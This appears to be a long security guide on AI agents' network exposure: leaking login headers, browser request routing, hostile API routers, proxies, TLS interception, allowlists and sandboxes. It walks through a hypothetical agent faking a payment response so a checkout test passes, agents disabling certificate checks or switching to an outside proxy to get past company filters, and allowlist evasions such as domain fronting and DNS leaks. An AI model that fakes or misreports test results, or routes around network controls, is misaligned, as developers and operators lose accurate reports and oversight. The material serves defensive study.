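OpenStack, software for running private clouds, needed this remedy in its own metadata system. A proxy passes each request to a metadata agent (an ordinary program, not a language model), which uses the request's headers to identify which virtual machine sent it. According to a release note published by OpenDev, which hosts the project's code, the proxy no longer lets users override these headers. It now always inserts the correct values and removes unnecessary fields.

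AWS and Azure refuse metadata requests that contain X-Forwarded-For. A client gains nothing by forging the header, since adding it gets the request refused. But the header's absence is weak evidence that a request is legitimate, because some proxies don't add it and an agent on the machine doesn't need a proxy.

### A login header sent to twelve hosts

An agent can also leak a header by accident. Suppose a developer asks a browser agent to test a shop's staging site, which requires a login token in a header. The agent sets the header and opens the front page. The page makes 40 requests, 22 of them to 11 other hosts that supply fonts, maps, visitor statistics and so on.

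If the browser attaches the header to every request, the 11 other hosts receive 22 copies of a working login token. This happens without an attack, and the page looks normal. Any of those hosts may log the header, and its staff or an intruder could find the token there and use it until it expires. If the browser limits the header to the staging site, only that host receives the token, in 18 requests.

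Browsers restrict cookies to the site that set them, or to related hosts under the same domain. An extra header has no such limit unless the tool adds one, usually by origin (the combination of scheme, host and port).

agent-browser has two ways to add a header, and they differ on this point. Its documentation describes the `--headers` option as limited to the origin of the URL. It lists the `set headers` command simply as "Extra HTTP headers", with no such limit, and new tabs inherit them. The source code of an older version, 0.19.0, is consistent with the broader reading. There, agent-browser passes the headers to the browser for the whole session, and the function has no way to specify an origin. An agent that uses this command on the staging site and then opens an unrelated page in a new tab may send the token there as well.

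Limiting the header to one origin can break a page. If the shop keeps its product data on a second host, that host is a different origin and does not receive the header, so the page loads without products. An agent trying to finish its task may then switch to the session-wide command, which fixes the page but leaks the token. A better fix would be to add the header for the second host too, or to have the shop use a login cookie that covers both.

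Passwords need the same kind of check. When agent-browser fills in a stored login on the page that is already open, it first compares the page's scheme, host and port with those saved for the login. If any of these differ, it withholds the password, even if the agent believes it has reached the right site. An operator can reduce the remaining risk by giving the agent a short-lived token for a test account. A proxy can also hold the token and add it only to requests for the right host, so the agent never has it.

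### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

agent-browser lets its user replace the User-Agent header with any text and can imitate a particular phone. Often an agent needs no disguise. If it drives a real copy of Chrome, its requests may carry Chrome's usual headers although nobody tried to deceive the site. A site that wants to treat people and agents differently therefore can't rely on User-Agent, and many sites look at other signals, such as typing rhythm or the network a request comes from.

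People disagree about whether an agent should have to identify itself, especially when it is doing a task that one person has just given it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing bots, accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching to an ordinary Chrome User-Agent when sites blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling the web. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, which Amazon said was not identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent working at a user's direction has the same permissions as the user.

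The comparison with a browser is partly right. People don't ask a shop's permission before choosing a browser, a screen reader or a password manager. A site that can recognise agents may also block them for commercial reasons, such as agents not looking at advertisements. But an agent, unlike a screen reader, can decide what to buy. If it misreads a page or follows injected text, the site may have to deal with a mistaken order or a compromised account, and it can't apply extra checks to agents it can't recognise. These security reasons are good grounds for disclosing that an agent is involved, but they don't settle whether a site may then refuse it.

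Even if an agent identifies itself in the User-Agent header, a site can't rely on the name, because anyone can copy it from a well-behaved agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for signing requests. The company behind an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its domain. It uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the host name, along with an expiry time. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Unlike Azure's metadata scheme, this needs no secret shared in advance, so any site can verify an agent it has never dealt with.

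The proposal builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024. The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025. The group's specifications were still drafts at the end of that year, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests, Cloudflare could verify such signatures, and AWS offered a preview of signing for its hosted agent browser.

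A valid signature shows which company's key signed a request, but not whether the user wanted it, since an agent under prompt injection also produces valid signatures. The private key also needs protection, because an agent that can read it could leak it, and anyone who obtained it could pose as the company's agents until the company replaced it. Signing is voluntary, so a site can use signatures to admit agents it trusts but needs other ways to detect agents that don't sign.

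## What can an agent change by rerouting requests or choosing a proxy?

Request routing lets an agent control the whole exchange, including the response, while setting a header changes one field of a request. The effects mostly stay inside the agent's own browser if it reroutes requests there, but changing a configuration file or a proxy can affect every program that relies on it.

### Interception inside the browser

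To route requests in agent-browser or Playwright, the agent gives a URL pattern and an action for any request that matches. agent-browser applies the action before the browser sends the request, so an agent that wants to affect the first page load has to set the route before it opens the page. With Playwright's MCP tools, described in *Network & Mocking*, if the agent supplies a status code or content, the page receives that as the response. If the agent supplies only header changes, the request continues to the server with those changes. Playwright's *Mock APIs* also describes how a test script can make the real request, edit the server's response and give the page the edited version.

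| Action | Does the server receive the request? | What does the page receive? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No | An error |
| Change headers | Yes, with the changes | The server's answer to the changed request |
| Substitute a response | No | Made-up content |
| Edit the response | Yes | The server's answer with edits |

The page's own code usually can't distinguish a made-up response from a real one. Encryption doesn't prevent the substitution, because the tool acts before the browser encrypts the request and after it decrypts the response.

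Playwright's MCP server leaves the routing tools off unless the operator enables its network capability. But an agent can set the same routes through a tool that runs Playwright code, which is listed beside ordinary tools such as taking a screenshot. Playwright describes the code tool as equivalent to remote code execution, since its scripts run in the server process, and advises enabling it only for trusted clients. An operator who wants to withhold request routing therefore has to withhold the code tool too.

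### A checkout test that passes while payments are down

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test the checkout page of a new online shop. When a customer presses the payment button, the page sends a request to a payment service and shows a thank-you message if the service returns a success response. The payment service is down on the day of the test.

The agent's first attempt ends in an error. It then sets a route that answers every request to the payment service with a success code and a fake payment confirmation. It presses the button again, the page shows a thank-you message, and the test passes. The payment service never received a request, and a real customer would still see the error.

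The route itself is acceptable. Developers often fake payment responses, and this test does show that the page handles a successful payment correctly. But it would be a mistake to report the test as evidence that customers can pay. An agent could do this without reading any hostile text, just because the developer asked for a passing test.

The last step in Playwright's error-handling example prevents this. The example fakes a server error, confirms that the page shows a suitable message, then removes the route and checks that the page recovers. The agent in the shop should likewise remove its routes and repeat the purchase in the payment service's test mode. Playwright's trace of a test shows whether the page's request reached the real API, but the agent may choose which parts of the trace to report. The payment service's own records are better evidence because the agent's browser cannot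 alter them.

If the service's records contain no transaction, the success message was false. An edited response is harder to catch because the service did receive a request. The developer has to compare the outcome the service recorded with the one the page showed. For example, the service may have recorded a declined card while the page reported a payment.

Browser routes can only intercept requests that the browser makes. If the shop's server contacts the payment service itself, the agent cannot use a browser route to intercept that exchange, but it can still fake the shop server's response to the page.

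### Whose traffic the agent can affect

The false payment response misleads only the agent and the people who read its report. An agent needs only a browser tool with request routing to cause this harm. A colleague who opens the same shop in another browser sees the real error, so the damage comes later, if the team relies on the test and releases the shop.

An agent can harm a user's logged-in session only if it controls a browser in which the user has logged in. It can then alter requests that a site will attribute to the user. If the user is watching the same window, the agent could also substitute a response that shows a false account balance or a confirmation for something that never happened.

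An agent can do as much damage by reading traffic as by changing it. The same-origin policy in browsers normally stops a script on one site from reading private data on another. For this reason, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate trust zone, and counts the model provider's servers as another. An agent that visits two sites can read responses from both, and the policy does not stop it from carrying data between them. In Playwright's MCP server, the tools for inspecting headers and content are always available, even when the operator has left routing off.

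An agent can affect other people's traffic only if it has write access to something they share, such as a proxy's settings, a company's DNS server or a project file that colleagues download. A route set in the agent's own browser affects only that browser's traffic.

### Recordings that contain login tokens

Developers often record a browser's traffic to find out why a page fails. The usual format is HAR (HTTP Archive), which stores the headers, cookies, timing and often the content of each request and response. By default, agent-browser's recordings include text responses of up to 2 MB each. According to the tool's documentation, users should treat these files as sensitive when pages use cookies, API keys or bearer tokens. A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so a leaked recording may give someone else access to the account.

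Playwright can also replay a HAR file, so a test can run against recorded responses without contacting the server. Playwright's documentation tells developers to commit the file to source control with their tests. Everyone with access to the repository can then read any tokens in the file, and deleting it later leaves a copy in the repository's history.

A shared recording can also spread a false result. Playwright's documentation explains how to edit a recorded response by hand, which is useful for creating test data. If the agent in the shop example put its made-up payment confirmation in the shared file, the checkout test would pass on every colleague's machine. Running the test in update mode replaces the edited response with a real one.

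A developer can limit the exposure by recording with a test account and a short-lived token. Playwright can restrict a recording to chosen URLs, which keeps out traffic from unrelated sites. agent-browser can omit response bodies, but this option isn't documented to remove headers and cookies, where login tokens usually are. Someone still has to search the file for secrets before sharing it.

### Rerouting through configuration

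Programs also read settings to decide where to send requests. One common setting is a service's base address, the beginning of the URL for every call to that service. Another is name resolution, which a machine's administrator can change by choosing a different DNS server or listing addresses in a local file. The proxy setting determines whether requests pass through another machine on the way.

The table shows what happens to an https request when someone changes each setting and the client still checks certificates.

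| Setting changed | Where does the request go? | Can the new machine read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base address | To a different host | Yes |
| Name resolution | To a different address under the same name | Only if it has a certificate for that name that the client accepts |
| Proxy | Through the proxy to the original host | Only if the client trusts the proxy's interception certificate |

The base address is the most dangerous of these to change because TLS does not protect against it. The client connects to the new hostname, and the server there can present a valid certificate for that name. The client then sends its API key to authenticate. A false DNS answer usually causes a certificate error instead, which interrupts the service but does not reveal the key.

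### The Claude Code advisory

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind before version 2.0.65, according to *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A project's settings file, which lets everyone working on the project use the same configuration, could change the base address for requests to the model. When a developer opened a project, Claude Code read this file and sent requests before asking whether the developer trusted the project. A malicious project could therefore redirect those requests and expose the developer's API key.

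In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point explain how they found the flaw. They used the base-address setting to send Claude Code's traffic through an intercepting proxy on their own machine, and saw the full API key in every request. The requests also seemed to include file names and recent commit messages from the project.

A stolen key could affect more than one developer. Anthropic lets teams keep files in shared workspaces, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed in their own workspace that one key gave access to files uploaded with another. GitHub rated the flaw medium severity (5.3 out of 10). That rating seems low for a team that keeps confidential files in a workspace, though it may suit a lone developer whose key has a spending limit.

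Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. Claude Code now sends no API requests until the developer accepts the trust prompt. Users with automatic updates received the fix, and those who update by hand need version 2.0.65 or later. Neither account reports thefts from real users.

The fix delays the setting's effect but still lets a project change the address. Santilli writes in *The Repository That Steals Your API Key* that he reported the address override to Anthropic, which called it documented behaviour. Anthropic responded similarly to *TrustFall*, a report by the security vendor Adversa AI on other dangerous project settings, saying that accepting the trust prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration.

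There is a reasonable case for that position, since a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which could do more damage than a changed address. But some developers only want the agent to explain unfamiliar code, and they can't tell from a general question about trust that their key will go to another company's server. They would have a better chance of noticing if the prompt named the new host. Claude Code could also refuse to take this address from a project file, as agent-browser refuses to take a proxy from one.

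In this flaw, the client program sent the requests itself, without the model's involvement. An agent could still create the same danger by editing the settings file. If someone then committed the change, it would reach every colleague who opened the project and accepted the prompt.

### Intermediaries between agents and models

Many developers change the base address to use an API router, a service that forwards language model requests to providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Routers can offer lower prices, a single key for many models, or access in regions that a provider does not serve.

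The client has an encrypted connection to the router, and the router has a separate one to the provider. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router can read everything the client and provider send each other, so it can steal secrets or rewrite the model's response. This is more dangerous with an agent because the response may be a command or a file edit. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) observes that a router can therefore change a software project itself, not only the text a developer reads.

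Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method in more detail. Liu and Shou's team ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed the commands that came back and watched their effects. The team planted its own AWS credentials and cryptocurrency key in the traffic to detect theft.

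| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used the planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with the planted key | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers inserted malicious code. The true share in this sample may be higher, because some routers hid their behaviour. One waited for 50 requests before it attacked, and another attacked only projects in certain programming languages, and only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval. A developer who tried either router briefly might have found nothing wrong. The test also couldn't detect a router that copied credentials without using them.

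These percentages don't apply to every kind of router. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study did not cover private enterprise services.

An honest router may also send traffic through a dishonest or insecure one. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up weakly secured routers as decoys. Other people used the leaked key to generate 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. According to Crosley, other people's agents were using relay paths that had come to include the decoys. A user chooses only the first router on such a path and can't see the others.

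*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and, more reassuringly, confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier study, because if 2% of routers were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The test requests were also short and harmless, with no planted credentials, so a router that attacked only more valuable targets would have passed.

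Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. An agent's software can guard against this by refusing any tool call it did not permit. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and one of them billed for the extra tokens. The routers might have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently. Hidden instructions would matter more to an agent's operator because they could change what the agent does.

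### Detecting or preventing a changed response

Liu and colleagues tested defences that an agent's operator can use without help from the router. Crosley reports that the best was a rule that blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted software packages. It stopped all 1,000 synthetic attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew the rule could get around it every time. Software that looked for suspicious patterns caught 89% of the plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Logging responses didn't block any attacks, but it would help an investigator find the affected sessions.

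None of these defences can establish what the model originally wrote. A provider could fix this by signing each response, which would let the client detect any change. Crosley writes that the study found no major provider doing this for tool calls. Signing would not stop the router from copying secrets, because the router receives them before the provider responds.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Wu and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system that addresses both problems. AEGIS forwards requests inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The client verifies the enclave before sending anything. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack in the paper's tests, but it works only if the router's operator installs it. A developer who can connect directly to the model provider can avoid the problem more easily by doing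 so.

### Routers that a company runs itself

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own router, but this puts many secrets in one place. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, connects to more than 100 model providers. The Hacker News (2026) reported a chain of three flaws that let an ordinary user take over the server, exposing every provider key and every prompt and response that passed through it. Version 1.83.14 contains the complete fix.

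Two further flaws let one user affect everyone else. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes a settings page that failed to check whether a logged-in user was an administrator, so any logged-in user could change the router's configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user redirect a request to their own server with the router's provider credentials attached. This made the router a confused deputy, because it used its own keys for a request that the user had redirected.

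An agent that sends its model requests through a company's router often holds an ordinary user's login, which would have been enough to exploit these flaws. An agent under prompt injection could therefore have threatened other people's traffic. Crosley notes that LiteLLM 1.97.0 and later are outside the affected ranges of all eleven advisories that the Python community's database added on 1 October 2026, including CVE-2026-84377. Giving each team its own router would also limit how many keys one flaw can expose.

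### Encrypted tunnels and TLS interception

An API router can read requests because the client addresses them to the router. An ordinary web proxy can usually read much less of an https request. The client asks the proxy to open a connection to a host and port, and the proxy then passes encrypted data in both directions. The client negotiates TLS with the destination through this tunnel and checks the destination's certificate itself.

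To intercept TLS traffic, the proxy creates a certificate for the requested host name and signs it with its own certificate authority. The client accepts the certificate only if that authority is in its certificate store, the list of authorities it trusts.

| What can the proxy's owner do? | Encrypted tunnel | TLS interception |
|---|---|---|
| See the host name and port | Yes | Yes |
| See the time and amount of traffic | Yes | Yes |
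| Read the path, headers and login tokens | No | Yes |
| Read pages and submitted forms | No | Yes |
| Alter a request or response unnoticed | No | Yes |

The left-hand column applies only to encrypted traffic. A proxy can read and change a plain http request without any special certificate.

The certificate store determines which programs trust an interception certificate. When agent-browser starts a browser on Linux, it can add the certificate to a private store that only this browser uses. Adding it to the operating system's store would usually make other programs trust it too. On macOS and Windows, agent-browser uses the operating system's store for the browser, so an operator cannot limit the certificate this way.

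Even in the private store, a certificate lasts longer than one command. The browser trusts it until someone removes or replaces it, so if an agent adds a certificate for one test, the browser may still trust it on the next website. Turning off certificate checks is worse, because any machine on the route can then impersonate any site.

### What moves to the proxy

An agent on a company laptop might choose an outside proxy because the company's proxy blocks a page the agent needs. This gives the outside proxy's owner some of the company's control over the traffic, even if the outside proxy never decrypts it.

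The proxy usually looks up the host name, so the company's DNS server doesn't receive the name and can't block it. A check that looks up the name on the laptop may also approve one address while the proxy connects to another, because the two lookups can return different answers.

When an agent uses an outside proxy, the company's network records only the connection to the proxy and perhaps the amount of data transferred. The list of websites the agent visited is in the proxy owner's records. If the agent leaks a file, the company's investigators may not be able to find out where it went without that owner's help.

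The destination sees the request coming from the proxy's address, so agent-browser suggests confirming that a proxy is working by opening a page that displays the visitor's address. A site under attack would trace the agent's requests to the proxy, and a site that accepts only the company's addresses would reject legitimate requests sent through an outside proxy.

An agent may be able to choose its own proxy even when the company has set one. The browser tool agent-browser reads the standard proxy variables that many companies set on their machines, but its own proxy variable takes precedence. An agent with command-line access can change that variable or the list of hosts that bypass the proxy, so the company's setting is only a default unless the network blocks every other outbound route.

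### Keeping these settings out of the agent's control

Most agents can start without interception commands. A developer who wants to test a failed payment can enable request routing for that session and turn it off afterwards. On Playwright, the operator also has to remove the code tool, for the reason given earlier. agent-browser can require approval before it runs scripts in a page, which limits another way to interfere with the page's requests. The final test of a feature should run with no routes set, and the agent's report should list any responses it faked in earlier tests.

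The operator should set proxies and base addresses outside the folder where the agent works, in files that the agent's account cannot edit. Playwright's MCP server, for instance, takes its proxy address from its startup configuration. This is enough to control the proxy if the agent has only the MCP tools. An agent with a command line could start another browser with different settings, so the network also has to enforce use of the proxy. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes in which web traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host machine. An agent that changes its proxy setting there may lose its connection, but its web traffic still has no other way out.

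Making configuration read-only stops an agent from changing a project's settings, but the existing settings may already be unsafe. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise developers to inspect configuration folders before opening a project, and to review changes to those folders as carefully as changes to code. A company can reduce the need for inspection by using tools that ignore base addresses and proxies set in project files.

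The certificate store needs similar protection, so the agent should run under an account that cannot add certificate authorities or turn off certificate checks. If the company's proxy intercepts TLS traffic, the operator can install the proxy's certificate before the agent starts, so the agent has no reason to request that permission. Developers who need to intercept encrypted traffic for a test can use a separate sandbox with test accounts, where a mistake would not expose any real user's login.

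## How do domain allowlists work, and what do they leave open?

An operator who controls an agent's proxy still has to decide which destinations to permit. Operators usually use a domain allowlist, which lists the host names the agent may contact, and a filter refuses all others. A program enforces this list, unlike the rules in TicketOracle's system prompt. But products interpret the same entry differently, and the list protects little if traffic can bypass the filter.

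### Checking a host name

Suppose the list allows example.com and its subdomains, and the agent requests a page from API.Example.com. The filter extracts the host name from the URL and converts it to a standard form, here api.example.com. Capital letters make no difference in host names, a final dot is optional, and names in other alphabets have an equivalent in plain letters. Without this step, the filter could allow one spelling of a host and block another. The program that makes the connection should also use the standardised name. Otherwise it may interpret an unusual URL differently from the filter and contact a host that the filter never checked.

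The filter then looks for a matching entry. An exact entry matches one host. A subdomain rule matches any name that ends in a dot followed by the listed domain. Without the dot, a rule for example.com would also match notexample.com, which a stranger could register.

Products differ on whether `*.example.com` includes example.com itself. It does in agent-browser but not in OpenAI's Codex, where operators write `**.example.com` to cover both the domain and its subdomains. Docker's *Network policies*, which documents an experimental version of the company's sandboxes, tells users to list both `example.com` and `*.example.com`. In that version and in Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on the host.

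Entries can also conflict. An operator may want to block all of example.com's subdomains except api.example.com. Docker's experimental version allowed this because the more specific rule took precedence. In Codex, deny rules always take precedence, so the exception would have no effect, and Docker now does the same. Published examples can be wrong. Several sample configurations in Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* end with a rule that denies every host, although OpenAI states that the all-hosts wildcard is valid only in allow rules. Testing a list is therefore safer than copying one. Docker has a command that reports whether the current policy would allow a given host, and Codex has one that runs a program under the sandbox's rules.

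If no entry matches, the filter should refuse the request, but some settings do the opposite. Docker's experimental version had an "allowlist mode" that permitted everything except the destinations the operator blocked. Docker's agent platform adds the selected policies together, so choosing the unrestricted Open policy alongside a narrower one allows every destination. If the combined list is empty, the account's default applies. Docker says that new accounts now refuse everything by default, but accounts created before this change still allow everything.

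The filter has to check every request, including redirects and requests for the files a page loads. In the earlier staging example, a list containing only the staging site would block the 22 requests to other hosts, and the page might lose its fonts and maps. agent-browser's documentation warns that most websites load files from shared delivery networks, so pages will break unless the operator lists those hosts too.

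### Where to enforce the list

Suppose an agent sends a report to https://files.example.com/team/report in the body of a POST request. The operator could check this request in the browser tool, during the DNS lookup, at a firewall that reads the start of the encrypted connection, or at a proxy that intercepts TLS. The table shows what a filter can read at each point.

| Place | Host | Path | Method | Body |
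|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tool | files.example.com | /team/report | POST | The report |
| Name lookup | files.example.com | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Firewall reading the TLS handshake | files.example.com, as the client states it | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Proxy with TLS interception | files.example.com | /team/report | POST | The report |

An allowlist enforced in the browser tool can check the whole request because the tool acts before the browser encrypts it. But the list covers only that browser, so it doesn't restrict a script that the agent runs from a command line. agent-browser describes its list as "not an operating-system firewall" and recommends network controls as well. It blocks some long-lived connections only on a best-effort basis, because the blocking relies on code inside the page that other scripts could in theory undo. Playwright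 also lets operators list allowed and blocked sites, but its warning that web content can escape the browser applies even with a list.

An allowlist can be applied at name lookup, where a DNS filter covers every program that uses the filtered DNS server. AWS's *Network architecture*, from a sample system for running agents, describes a DNS firewall that blocks lookups of unlisted domains in enforcement mode. In observation mode it only logs them, so it gives no protection until the operator switches modes. Even in enforcement mode, the filter has no effect on connections that need no lookup or on lookups sent to a different DNS server. AWS notes that its separate network firewall can filter those lookups.

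A firewall can enforce a domain allowlist by reading the host name that the client normally sends at the start of a TLS connection. This field, called Server Name Indication (SNI), lets a server with many sites present the right certificate. It is usually unencrypted, and AWS says its firewall can filter on it without decrypting anything. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, applies this to AgentCore Browser, the agent browser that AWS hosts. The browser runs in a private part of the network with no direct internet access, and its traffic leaves through the firewall. AWS calls this the first layer of a larger defence. In the sample request, the amount of traffic would be the firewall's only hint as to whether the agent was uploading a report or downloading one.

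An **intercepting proxy** can see as much as the browser tool and covers many more programs, but each program has to trust its certificate. Programming languages look for certificates in different places, so simedw, a blogger whose company runs agents in sandboxes, lists five separate settings for this in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. If one is missing, some program will report a certificate error. simedw warns that an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, and may also turn them off in the code it writes. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and reject the proxy's even when all the settings are correct. Docker's experimental version let operators exempt the hosts these programs connect to from decryption, but the proxy could then check only the host and port.

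By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it sees roughly what the firewall in the table sees.

### Closing the other routes

A filter can only check requests that reach it. The standard proxy variables don't guarantee this, because an agent can change them and a program can ignore them and open a direct connection. simedw's company sets these variables only for convenience, not for security.

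According to the company, its second design put the agent on an internal network with no route to the internet and connected the proxy to both that network and the outside. This was better, but the agent could still make name lookups, contact other ports on the proxy, and perhaps reach services on the host machine. The current design adds a firewall that accepts connections only to the proxy's address and port. It also drops name lookups, and it disables IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because the firewall's existing rules cover only the older one.

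Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses the same principle on a developer's own machine. On Linux, each command starts in a separate network environment with no connection to the developer's network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks the command from making any connection except to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each host name against the list. According to Anthropic, a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything, even a host on the list, so an agent can't get around the list by ignoring the proxy. The restriction also affects most database drivers, which is a real inconvenience.

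Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that restricting network access also requires restricting file access. If a command could rewrite Claude Code's settings or the files that run when a shell starts, a later command might get network access that the first one lacked. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to those files. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because developers no longer had to approve each command that stayed within the limits. It gives no figure for attacks prevented.

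Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The web fetch tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A local MCP server can therefore contact a host that the sandbox blocks, even though an operator might assume that host is unreachable. Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container or virtual machine if everything has to be isolated together.

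Some exceptions come from settings that let commands run outside the sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In manual mode, a developer has to approve the retry unless a rule already allows the command, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs without a prompt. An operator can turn these retries off. If a component that the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, unless the operator has set it to refuse to start.

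### What the products permit by default

The table compares the products as they come, before an operator changes anything.

| Product | Network access for the agent's commands | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine | Off | Nothing |
| Codex in the cloud | Off once setup has finished | The operator chooses when turning access on |
| Claude Code | No sandbox limit until someone turns the sandbox on; permission rules still apply | Nothing; the first request to a new host needs approval |
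| Docker sandboxes | The user has to choose a preset | Depends on the preset |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | The most restrictive options that AWS offers for it | Uses network modes, with no domain list of its own |

The two Codex rows describe safe starting settings, but the protection depends on how an operator changes them. For cloud tasks, OpenAI offers an empty allowlist, an allowlist of common software sources, or unrestricted access. On a developer's machine, network access is unrestricted if the operator turns it on without the separate filter.

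The experimental version of Docker's sandbox allowed every public destination by default unless the operator blocked it. Docker's *Local policy* says the program now asks the user to choose one of three presets before it runs a sandbox. Open allows everything. Balanced, the highlighted option in the documented menu, allows common development sites and blocks the rest. Locked Down blocks even the agent's model provider, so the agent can't work until that host is allowed. Configuration packages for particular agents can add their own network rules automatically, even under Locked Down.

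AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code for agents in Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Resource management* describes a sandbox mode with limited access to AWS services such as file storage, a public mode with internet access, and a mode that connects the tool to the customer's private cloud network. AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* requires operators to specify the network mode when they create a custom interpreter.

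In the private mode, an AgentCore runtime connects to a private network and has no internet access until the operator adds a route, according to Classmethod's *AgentCore Runtime VPC Mode Network Requirements Summary*. It can still reach whatever that network exposes to it, which may include databases and internal APIs. An operator who considers only leaks to the internet might choose this mode as the safer one and expose the services described in the second section.

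### What can pass through an allowed domain

A domain name identifies the company that runs a site, but a code host such as github.com serves content from anyone who opens an account. If an operator allows github.com so that an agent can download a library, the agent may also read instructions a stranger has injected there or send data to a stranger's account. Anthropic and Docker both warn about this.

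Ready-made lists contain many such domains. OpenAI's list of common software sources has about 70 entries, including github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, states that researchers have demonstrated ways to leak data through this list that still work. Docker's Balanced preset has included all of Azure Blob Storage since version 0.35.0. Microsoft gives each customer's storage account its own subdomain there, so this entry allows an agent to contact accounts unrelated to its operator.

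Codex's option to allow only read-only HTTP methods blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still put a secret in a URL. simedw acknowledges that his company's system has the same limit, since data can still leave through any permitted destination. An allowed service may also contact other hosts on the agent's behalf, and a filter on the agent's own traffic can't block those requests.

The host a client names may also differ from the service it reaches. In domain fronting, the name visible outside the encryption is allowed, but the encrypted request names a different site on the same shared hosting network, and the network delivers the request there. A filter that reads only the visible name will approve the request. Anthropic says code in Claude Code's sandbox could do this, because the proxy relies on the name the client supplies. A proxy that intercepts TLS can compare the two names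 and refuse the request if they differ.

Anthropic advises operators who need this protection to supply their own decrypting proxy. They then have to rebuild the allowlist in that proxy, because Claude Code doesn't apply its own domain lists to traffic that the custom proxy handles. The built-in proxy has an experimental decryption option, but it is meant to protect credentials and adds no content filtering.

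DNS lookups can also leak data, because the name being looked up can contain information and the lookup normally ends at a DNS server run by the domain's owner. For this reason, simedw's company removes DNS from its sandboxes and has the proxy look up names. The proxy should check each name against the allowlist before looking it up, or the same leak could happen through the proxy. It also has to check the address that comes back, since an allowed name can resolve to a private address.

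Filters themselves have had flaws. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-66479 documents one in an earlier version of Anthropic's sandbox software. Operators can catch some of these flaws by updating promptly and checking after each update that the sandbox still blocks a host that isn't on the list.

### Do strict lists make agents useless?

Neither an agent researching an unfamiliar topic nor its operator can know in advance which sites the agent will need, so a strict allowlist would remove most of the agent's value. Even for programming, OpenAI says finding the right domains may take some trial and error. An operator who tires of refused requests may end up allowing every domain, which is worse than a moderately broad list.

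The objection is much weaker for an agent that builds and tests one known project. Such a project usually gets its software from a few sources, and the agent may need them only at the start. In Codex's cloud version, the agent therefore works offline by default after setup. Codex also removes the secrets configured for the task before the agent starts. To look things up, Codex by default searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, but the indexed text may still contain injected instructions.

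An operator can also require approval for unlisted hosts instead of refusing them outright. Vaughan (2026), in *Running Codex Safely*, reports that OpenAI's own use of Codex permits expected destinations and requires approval for unknown ones. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists network policies as one control among several, along with managed settings and logs of what the agent did. Requiring approval keeps the agent useful, but it brings back the problem that people approve nearly everything. Claude Code's auto mode limits each approval to a single command. Claude names the extra hosts the command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and approved hosts are open only to that command while it runs. The classifier can still misjudge a request, but a mistaken approval exposes much less than a permanent allowlist entry would.

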